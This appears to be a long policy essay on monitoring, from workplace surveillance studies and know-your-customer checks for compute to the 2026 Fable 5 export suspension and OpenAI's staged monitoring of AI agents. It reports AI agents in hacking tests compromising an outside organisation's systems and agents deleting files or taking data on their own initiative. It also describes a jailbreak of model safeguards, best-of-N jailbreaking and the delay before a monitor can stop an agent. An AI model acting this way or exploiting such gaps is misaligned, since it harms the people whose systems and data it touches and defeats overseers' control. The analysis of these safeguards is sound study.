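Thiel and colleagues advise managers to use monitoring to empower employees and not to punish them. Monitoring to help workers develop, the kind experts recommend most, may well be gentler, but few studies have tested this. In Ravid and colleagues' draft, workers had worse attitudes when employers monitored them to judge their performance (−0.20, with a range of −0.38 to −0.03). Attitudes were better when the aim was development (0.20), but that figure is based on three groups and has a range of −0.26 to 0.61. None of the draft's studies of monitoring for development measured stress.

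Ravid and colleagues also pooled studies that compared one form of monitoring with another. Workers had better attitudes when their employer told them more about the monitoring and when it was less invasive. But monitored workers in the draft reported more stress whether the employer tracked their work or their location, and whether it collected data continuously or from time to time. The GAO's 2025 review, however, found that stress depended partly on how open employers were.

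Monitoring seems to be more stressful when it comes with feedback, which is surprising because managers usually regard feedback as a benefit of monitoring. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Feedback may not be the cause, though, because all 11 groups without feedback were in laboratories, three of the four groups with feedback were in workplaces, and workplace studies find more stress anyway. Monitored workers with performance targets were less satisfied with their jobs, but this evidence is weaker still because it comes from two groups with 120 people in total.

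Monitoring can change behaviour even when employers punish hardly anyone. Restaurant managers rarely fired thieves, but theft still fell. In the phone factory, the students saw only a few warnings, but the workers still hid their best ideas.

Thiel and colleagues also recommend letting employees help decide when monitoring is appropriate and see their own data. The advice is sensible, but their experiment tested the effects of respect and payment, not of giving employees a say in the rules. They mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance by about 70%, though people may accept monitoring and still find it stressful.

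The phone factory is a better argument for consulting workers. Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible. But after the engineers put up a curtain between two lines, a worker remarked that the workers could be much more productive with curtains all the way around. Bernstein dropped the original plan and tested the worker's idea.

### How far the comparison with AI services goes

An employee usually depends on one employer for most of their income and cannot move part of the job to a firm that monitors less. A business that buys AI services can use several suppliers and keep confidential work away from any that store prompts. Its managers may dislike the monitoring, but they do not risk their livelihoods each time they use the service. Monitoring therefore probably causes most business customers less stress than the findings on employees suggest, unless only one supplier has a model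 good enough for the work.

AI companies also monitor for a different purpose. They look for misuse, as Restaurant Guard did, and do not grade their customers' work or set targets for it. The restaurant study gives some reason to expect that this will deter people who know what counts as misuse and believe that someone will trace it to them. But Restaurant Guard searched sales records that the restaurants already kept, while an AI company that stores every prompt also records how its customers work, including the drafts and false starts that Bernstein's workers preferred to keep out of sight.

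The workplace evidence applies most directly to people whose employer chooses an AI service for them. They cannot switch to another supplier, and both the employer and the AI company may keep what they type. Their agreement may have little legal force because they could lose their job for refusing. Some will quietly use a tool their employer has not approved.

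## Identity checks for computing power and AI models

Unlike an employer recording its workers' screens, a cloud provider or AI company may know only a customer's email address and payment card. If it closes an account for misuse, the same person can open another. Proposals to govern AI through the companies that supply it therefore often start with identifying customers, and many borrow from the know-your-customer rules that banks follow.

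### How banks check their customers

When someone applies for an account, the bank collects identifying details and verifies them against documents or official registers. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, so that criminals cannot hide behind a shell company. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) links these duties to a recommendation of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under the same recommendation, the bank should also understand why the customer wants the account.

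The bank then rates each customer's risk and looks harder at those with higher ratings. It keeps monitoring the account after it opens, because a change in how the customer uses it can reveal what the paperwork did not. A typical warning sign is a café that deposits far more cash than it could plausibly take in. The bank reports suspicious activity to the government, which in the United States means the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. A company that checks a customer's passport but never monitors the account has copied only the start of this process.

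From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce American banks' reporting duties, and the banks largely ignored them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts across days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

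LexisNexis Risk Solutions, one of the firms that bought GM's driving data, also sells compliance services to banks. It estimated that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Those figures cover more than KYC, and the company gains if banks think the problem is large.

The benefits are harder to measure. Reports jumped after the Bank of Boston penalty, which shows that banks feared fines but not that investigators caught more criminals. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports further. That figure leaves out laundering that criminals never attempted because they expected to be caught, which nobody can observe directly.

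Identity checks also shut out lawful customers who lack a passport or proof of address, however little risk they pose. In a 2017 World Bank survey, about a fifth of adults without a bank account gave missing documents as one of their reasons.

### From bank accounts to data centres

Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in American export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. The government also had no systematic way to find out who was training the most powerful models. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on any customer whose computing use passed a set threshold.

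The customer would supply its proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, and say what it planned to do with the computing power. It would also give the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and owners. The provider would compare these with sanctions lists, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose and report high-risk customers to the government. The provider already bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total calculations, so it would not need to read the customer's code or data.

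Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot recall a chip. They therefore opposed a ban on all Chinese customers and favoured restricting only organisations on a US government list. They accepted that a provider would struggle to verify what a customer was doing, particularly on services designed so that the provider cannot see the data.

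In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers. Besides identifying customers and keeping records, providers would secure their data centres, verify some of what customers told them and cut off those who broke the rules. The checks would cover American as well as foreign customers. Heim and colleagues argued that basic technical data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically tested such methods against customers who disguise their work.

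### What a computing threshold catches

The US government used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold for AI developers in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. An operation here is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and a training run keeps it busy 40% of the time. The chip-time needed to reach the threshold is

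10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A developer with 25,000 chips would need nearly four months.

Few customers spend that much, and a cloud provider is unlikely to sign a $140 million contract without knowing the customer. At this level, the check adds little to what the provider knows about the customer's name, but it does require a search for the real owners and a report to the government. The burden is small because such companies have already given their banks much of the same information. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of 2023 that cost an estimated $50 million to train. They expected it to cover only a handful of models.

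A fixed threshold covers more developers over time. Egan and Heim expected the computing used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, a developer who uses a tenth of the threshold today would reach it in about 20 to 40 months. But developers also learn to get the same results with fewer calculations, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly for both reasons.

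Customers could also split their work, as the bank depositors split their deposits. A developer that spread the run evenly across five providers would spend about $28 million with each, so none would see a customer near the threshold. Providers could catch this by comparing records, though Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may limit what rivals can share. Splitting a single training run between distant data centres slows it down, which gives some protection.

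The threshold does nothing to stop people from misusing a finished model. Renting 100 chip-hours costs $200 and may be enough to run a model that someone else trained, but it is only about one 700,000th of the amount that would trigger a check. Most people use a ready-made model through a website or app instead of renting chips, and Heim and colleagues left such services out of their proposal.

### The law in 2026

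In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The National Law Review explained that providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment sources, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have had to collect details of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

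The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule would harm internet users who value the privacy of their data. The think tank ITIF agreed with the government's aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would not work. The rule was based on two orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. The other, a 2021 order that called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, did not depend on Executive Order 14110. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, and it seems to have gone no further.

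A narrower KYC duty took effect in January 2026, through a rule in the Federal Register (2026). An American company that wants a licence to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China must certify that the buyer will check who uses them remotely. The American company must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. A Chinese data centre may therefore have to identify its customers to satisfy an American regulator, even though American cloud providers have no general duty to do so.

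The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, has advised companies since 2009 that giving customers remote access to software is not an export. This is why Chinese companies can rent chips that they cannot buy. If reports of how much they rent are right, renting would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60% in 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS.

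The act that IAPS analyses would let BIS control remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The House text is broad and could cover the use of finished AI models. The Senate's version covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, and only by people and organisations tied to countries such as China and Russia. IAPS considers this too narrow, because the same customers could still train a model on a service where the provider manages the machines.

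The EU's AI Act puts its duties on developers instead of cloud providers. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission. On the same assumptions as before, training at that threshold costs about $14 million, so the EU's rule covers smaller runs than the American one did. The Act does not require cloud providers to run KYC checks, and the EU's data protection law restricts how they handle personal data.

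### Checks on people who use AI models

A check on every user of a popular model would affect far more people than any computing threshold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If an identity check wrongly rejects one lawful customer in a hundred, it will probably reject none when ten companies have to take it, but about a million when 100 million people do.

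AI companies have mostly avoided this by asking only some customers for more proof. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls that four AI providers offer, finds that the providers identify the business accounts that use their models and keep logs connecting each request to an account. This falls short of full KYC. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows for identity documents, biometric data (such as a face scan) and proof of age, which the company collects only in certain circumstances.

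OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for developers who build products on its models. Someone acting for the organisation submits a government-issued identity document, and the organisation can then use models and features that OpenAI withholds from unverified accounts. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. But the document identifies one person, who may not be the one writing the prompts.

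In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who defend computer systems. Much of their work looks like an attack, since a defender has to find a weakness before fixing it, so a cautious model may refuse to help. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for whole teams, and in return the model refuses fewer of their legitimate requests.

Anthropic goes further and reserves a separate version of its model for organisations it has vetted. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. When Mythos 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests to stop the dangerous ones, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

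In these schemes, customers give up anonymity in exchange for a more capable or less restricted model. People who refuse keep the ordinary service, so the arrangement is closer to the insurer's discount than to monitoring at work. They lose more if the company requires the check for its best general model, as OpenAI did with some of its models for developers.

An identity check does not reveal what a customer intends to do. A verified security researcher can still attack someone, though the company can then identify the attacker to the police. For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied on choosing organisations with a reason to need the model. This takes far more work per customer than checking a passport and would be hard to extend to millions of people.

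### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide, including inside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

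Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

To tell which users were foreign under the export rules, Anthropic would have needed to know their immigration status as well as their citizenship. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules do not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign. Many people also use Anthropic's models through other businesses' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned those businesses that they might have to control access by foreign staff even when an autonomous agent was sending the requests. Such an agent may serve both Americans and Canadians, and it has no nationality of its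 own to check.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could also write the exploit code. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but a US government testing centre also judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

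Opposition grew while the models were off. On 18 June, a congressional letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), raised questions about the new use of export powers. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He did not exempt anyone for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). For the next few days, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, the version built to be safe for the public.

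The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

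### Precision or exclusion

Supporters of identity checks can point out that a company able to sort its users would not have needed to cut off everyone. Americans could have kept Fable 5, and officials could have aimed the order at the people who worried them. One legal provision Lutnick cited concerns military and intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. An order limited to those users would have spared a hospital in Canada, but only if Anthropic could tell the hospital from the users it had to block. Egan and Heim had argued much the same about cloud computing, where good information about customers allows narrow restrictions instead of broad ones.

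But the government barred every foreign national from using the model, including citizens of allied countries. A working nationality check would have let Anthropic carry out that order exactly as written. It would have spared Americans the shutdown, but foreign users would still have lost the model. The ban might also have lasted longer, because the general shutdown gave American businesses a reason to complain, and foreign users have much less influence over US policy.

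The legal basis for the order was also weak. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that the department has said in published opinions that remote access to software is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its code or parameters. The government could reply that a foreign company can train a rival model on enough of those answers. The essay responds that the rules let foreigners in the United States receive finished software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

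Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's side. Export controls have long covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and if officials believed that foreigners could get dangerous hacking abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and argue about the details later. The case is weaker because other models could do the same things. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Once a company has built a nationality check to comply with a well-reasoned order, it can use the same check to comply with a hasty one.

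The suspension was lifted in two steps, without checks on the nationality of individual users. For Mythos 5, officials approved organisations and allowed their foreign staff to use the model too. For Fable 5, Anthropic fixed the safeguard that had worried the government. This suggests that vetting organisations makes sense for a model with few safeguards, and that better safeguards are more effective than nationality checks for a model sold to the public. Vetting organisations also risks excluding some of them, since the government chose the first ones approved and all were American. On the day of the Mythos 5 exemption, another AI developer released its newest models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government.

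An AI company can limit the danger by collecting less information. To keep out someone it has banned, it needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person. It can do this without recording where that person was born. An outside firm could inspect the passport, confirm that its holder has no other account and pass nothing else on. A company that did this could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, and if it received another order like the one in June, it would again have to switch off the model for everyone.

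## Monitoring AI agents and the people who use them

An AI company can use an identity check to learn who opened an account, but an agent working from that account may take hundreds of actions that nobody reviews. Chan and colleagues worried that an agent can take several consequential steps before a person notices, and that it can do things its user lacks the expertise to do alone. They proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn how people use agents. Each can be mild or very intrusive, depending on its design. Chan and colleagues called for more research rather than immediate adoption.

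### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a label showing that an AI agent took part in an interaction. The company that runs the agent, called the deployer, attaches it to the agent's output, for example as a watermark in an image or a line of code in a request to a website. The mildest version reveals only that some agent is involved, so people know they are not dealing with a human. A more intrusive version is unique to one agent and links to an "agent card", which could list the agent's goal, the tools it can use, its safety test results and the identity of its user. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running a financial scam, it could trace the identifier on the payments to the card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down.

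In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. Either the deployer or the operator of a website or tool the agent uses can do this without storing anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without keeping the chat. Because the software must decide at once, it is best suited to clear rules, such as which tools an agent may use. The software can detect some problems only by combining information about many agents, which is more intrusive. For example, a price rise by one agent is ordinary but may be collusion if many agents raise prices together.

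Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what went wrong. Deployers and tool operators can each keep their own. The lightest logs store only summaries or samples. The fullest store everything the agent does, and a regulator might require these where the risks are high. Logs may have to outlast the agent, because some harm takes years to appear. If a company lets an agent choose its staff, for example, a bias may become visible only after many hiring decisions. Of the three measures, detailed logs kept for years are the hardest to reconcile with privacy.

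As agents take over more of what people do, information about agents reveals more about their users. It is also easier to collect than information about people acting for themselves, because much of it passes through the deployer. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse this information for surveillance. They want the amount of data collected to depend on the risk, and each person with access to see only as much detail as they need. A researcher studying trends might get only totals, while an investigator seeking a named user's records would have to show a compelling need.

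They also worry about concentration of power. If banks and websites accept only agents from approved deployers, users will feel pressure to choose those deployers, even ones that log too much or work badly in the user's language. Asking cloud providers to watch the remaining agents would create a similar problem, because a handful of companies dominate that market and monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Possible remedies include offering free, open-source identifiers that anyone could attach to an agent, or requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens.

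### Which measures companies have adopted

Identifiers have made the least progress. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Most did not disclose by default, to users or anyone else, that they were AI. The index was based on documents and demonstrations, not on tests of the agents' behaviour. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, so outsiders know little about how most of these companies control their agents.

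One kind of identifier now in use is for the user, not the agent. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses building products on its models attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a scrambled but consistent version of the end user's name or email address. It lets OpenAI link requests from the same person without learning who that person is, but it does not show a website that its visitor is an agent.

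Companies have gone much further with real-time monitoring. Logs are also common, and the 2026 dispute over data retention was about who should hold them. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. These three developers, and the cloud companies that run models for them, can therefore monitor most well-known agents, whatever brand the customer sees. This is close to the concentration that Chan and colleagues feared, although it came about without any rule requiring approved deployers.

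### From the first flag to a stopped task

OpenAI first built much of its monitoring for internal use, including to monitor the coding agents its staff work with. It expanded the system in 2026 after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which agents being tested on their hacking ability compromised an outside organisation's systems. Until then, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

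The expanded system, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes, works in stages:

1. Simple classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word.
2. If a classifier finds something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the whole sequence of actions and any reasoning the model has written down. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
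3. If a critical security breach seems likely, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step favours stopping, since staff do not have to prove that anything is wrong. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert, so an agent could carry on for about an hour after the system first detects a problem. That is quick for a human team but slow compared with the speed at which the agent works. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the usual ways of supervising someone who acts for another, including monitoring, may not work for software that operates at superhuman speed and scale.

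The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That helps explain the staged design, in which a check that uses little computing power covers everything and one that uses more covers only what the first flags.

When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, it extended a similar system to customers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this "misalignment monitoring" covers all external use of Astra where the model uses tools. But *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, excludes one of the interfaces through which outside software can reach the models, though other safety checks apply there.

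Outside OpenAI, the customer often decides whether to continue. If the system pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and let the agent go on. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether it is safe to continue. When a business uses the model through its own software, a stopped conversation cannot resume. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not approve each step in advance, so the agent may already have deleted files by the time the task stops.

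Asking the customer makes sense because they know better than OpenAI what the agent was supposed to do. But a user who delegated the job because they did not understand it may be unable to judge the monitor's findings. Users on a phone, and customers who have refused storage through a zero data retention agreement, get no detailed explanation of why the monitor stopped their work.

### Misuse by users and misconduct by agents

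OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by the user and misconduct by the agent as separate dangers. Monitoring for misuse protects other people from the customer, while monitoring for misconduct also protects the customer, whose data a misbehaving agent may expose or destroy.

The fair response also depends on whether the user or the agent was responsible. A company can reasonably close the account of someone who uses an agent to steal data. If the agent took the data on its own initiative, the user may have done nothing worse than give it too much access. The company should then stop the task, tell the user and correct the model. OpenAI accepts part of this in its guide for developers, which explains that a misconduct flag does not establish that the user broke a policy, or even that the agent went against its instructions.

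Suspected misuse has more serious consequences, which increase in steps. With GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, a request about hacking or biology could trigger an extra automated check that delayed the answer or withheld it. An account that made many such requests could temporarily have its requests on every subject checked. OpenAI told customers that notices about these checks did not by themselves mean it had found a violation.

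If suspicious activity passes a further threshold, OpenAI can suspend access to its models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that when a business attaches safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The identifiers are optional, but a business that omits them may lose access for its whole organisation because of one customer. This gives businesses a strong reason to make their users traceable, much as the insurer's surcharge would have given drivers a reason to accept a device.

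Companies will find it hard to keep the two kinds of monitoring apart. Suppose an agent testing a firm's website breaks into a supplier's database. This is misuse by the user if the user asked for the break-in, and misconduct by the agent if the user asked only for a test of the website. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, so the monitor has to examine the user's instructions, and it may find evidence against the user while looking for a fault in the agent.

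Data that a company collects to help its customers can harm them, as the Smart Driver data did when General Motors sold it. An AI company could guard against this by promising that a misconduct flag will not count against a customer unless a separate check finds misuse.

### When OpenAI contacts the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence. Automated systems check what users write and how they behave, and trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

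CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI directed people at risk of harming themselves to helplines and, out of respect for their privacy, did not automatically refer them to the police. OpenAI's separate policy on threats to others still angered people when the company disclosed it in 2025, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

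In February 2026 OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. An 18-year-old had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it. They found no credible and imminent planning, the threshold for telling the police. Some employees had considered alerting the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Lethbridge Herald's *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026).

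By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed the threshold. Staff can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new rule. OpenAI also had a system to detect banned users who return, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

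The software and the reviewers had both identified the first account as dangerous, so better detection would not have changed the decision about it. That decision depended on how much evidence OpenAI wanted before involving the police. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

The police can also request user data from OpenAI. Its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose this data in response to a valid legal demand, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Investigators can therefore seek a stored conversation that no monitor flagged.

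### Why watching an agent means watching its user

A monitor has to read an agent's instructions to tell whether the agent followed them, and it often has to read much more. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find out why a supplier has not been paid. The agent searches the manager's email, opens several invoices and a spreadsheet of bank details, and drafts a reply. A full record of the task would contain the request, the supplier's account number, messages from colleagues and perhaps an email about someone's sick leave that came up in the search.

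An agent's log can be more detailed than the Florida marketing company's screenshots, because it can include every document the agent opened and its stated reason for opening each one. Chan and colleagues note that such logs may count as personal data under European law when an agent has access to files about identifiable people. Those people, such as the colleague on sick leave, never agreed to the AI company's terms.

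Employers may learn more about their staff as well. OpenAI lets organisations receive misconduct alerts about agents that employees use in ChatGPT and Codex, and about agents in software the organisations have built on OpenAI's models. For that software, the alert contains no transcript, but it includes reference numbers that the organisation can use to find the task in its own records, and sometimes a category of concern. An alert about an agent's mistake could then lead a manager to the employee who gave the instructions.

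Software can examine all this without any person seeing it. In a system like OpenAI's, staff usually get involved only after the software flags something, so the loss of privacy depends heavily on how often it flags people who have done nothing wrong.

### Why most misuse flags can be false

OpenAI accepts that its monitors can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless activity if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a company handles 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

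Real flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions, but there are almost 100,000 of those for every malicious one. If the company banned users automatically at the first flag, it would act on about 105 harmless sessions for each malicious one. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how many sessions are malicious, but the same problem arises whenever misuse is much rarer than false alarms.

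Human review helps less than one might expect. At ten minutes per flag, checking 10,095 flags takes about 210 eight-hour working days. Suppose reviewers uphold 95% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones. They would ban the users behind 90 malicious sessions and 500 harmless ones, so about five bans in six would still be wrong.

Adding a second automated check before the human review changes the result. In the table below, this check keeps 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, while the reviewers' accuracy stays the same.

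| Stage | Malicious sessions remaining | Harmless sessions remaining | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second automated check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| After human review | 86 | 5 | 94% |

Reviewers now have 190 cases, which take about 32 hours to review, and most of the people they ban deserve it. Far fewer innocent users have a stranger read their conversations. However, 14 malicious sessions get through, compared with 10 when reviewers check every flag themselves.

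The table is optimistic because it assumes that the second check and the reviewers are no more likely to misjudge a session the first detector wrongly flagged than any other harmless session. A security researcher testing a client's network may look like an attacker at every stage. False flags would fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people, and each added stage would remove fewer of those flags than the table assumes.

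Repeated flags can also be misleading. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who runs 1,000 harmless sessions has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag, even if the errors are random. A company that counts flags without adjusting for usage will treat its heaviest users as its most suspicious. Programs such as Trusted Access for Cyber, which verify defenders in advance, reduce this problem for the people they admit.

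Misconduct by agents may be much more common than malicious use, in which case a larger share of flags would be correct. That share could fall as agents improve. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If misconduct becomes rarer and the false-alarm rate stays the same, users will see more needless pauses for each justified one, and some will probably start approving the paused actions without reading the findings.

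A needless pause briefly delays the user, while a mistaken ban can take away a tool they work with. Weak evidence is therefore enough to pause a task, but a ban should require human review and a chance to reply. Reporting someone to the police requires even stronger evidence, because an appeal can't undo a visit from armed officers. With its looser threshold for reporting, OpenAI should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it will probably also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

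Whoever hears an appeal must be able to re-examine the evidence, which is one argument for keeping a record of flagged conversations. Appeals also have to be quick. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, a customer who thinks a suspension is wrong can contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ends, but a business that depends on the model could lose several days' work while it waits.

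An appeal is also useless if the company cannot reverse its decision. In guidance on GPT-5 that focused on biological and chemical risks, OpenAI told businesses that after a high-confidence violation it would block the user's safety identifier from all future requests to the model. It also said it could not currently unblock an individual identifier, so a wrongly blocked user would stay blocked even after proving the mistake.

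## Who holds the records: the 2026 dispute over data retention

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers argued over who should keep the conversations needed to re-examine a flag. Until 9 June, Anthropic's position was that nobody should keep them for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. On that date, it changed its position to keeping them itself. On 1 September, it announced a system that would let customers keep the records instead.

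### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The June rule covered Anthropic's Mythos-class models and any later model that the company judges similarly capable. By November it applied to six models. It applied to ZDR customers whether they bought from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although Amazon and Google kept the stored data for customers of their own AI services. The rule changed nothing for consumers or for companies whose staff used the ordinary Claude chat service. It had little effect for most of its first three weeks because the June suspension had taken Fable 5 offline.

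Anthropic wanted stored text so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, the trick of sending hundreds of variations of one prompt. If the safeguards stop 99% of the variations, someone who sends 300 of them still has a good chance of success:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could notice hundreds of blocked requests from one account without storing any text. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ZDR. Storing the text helps when an attacker spreads the variations across many accounts, or when no single request looks suspicious.

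Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a better example, which Axios published. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask either question, and the questions suggest an attack only when seen together.

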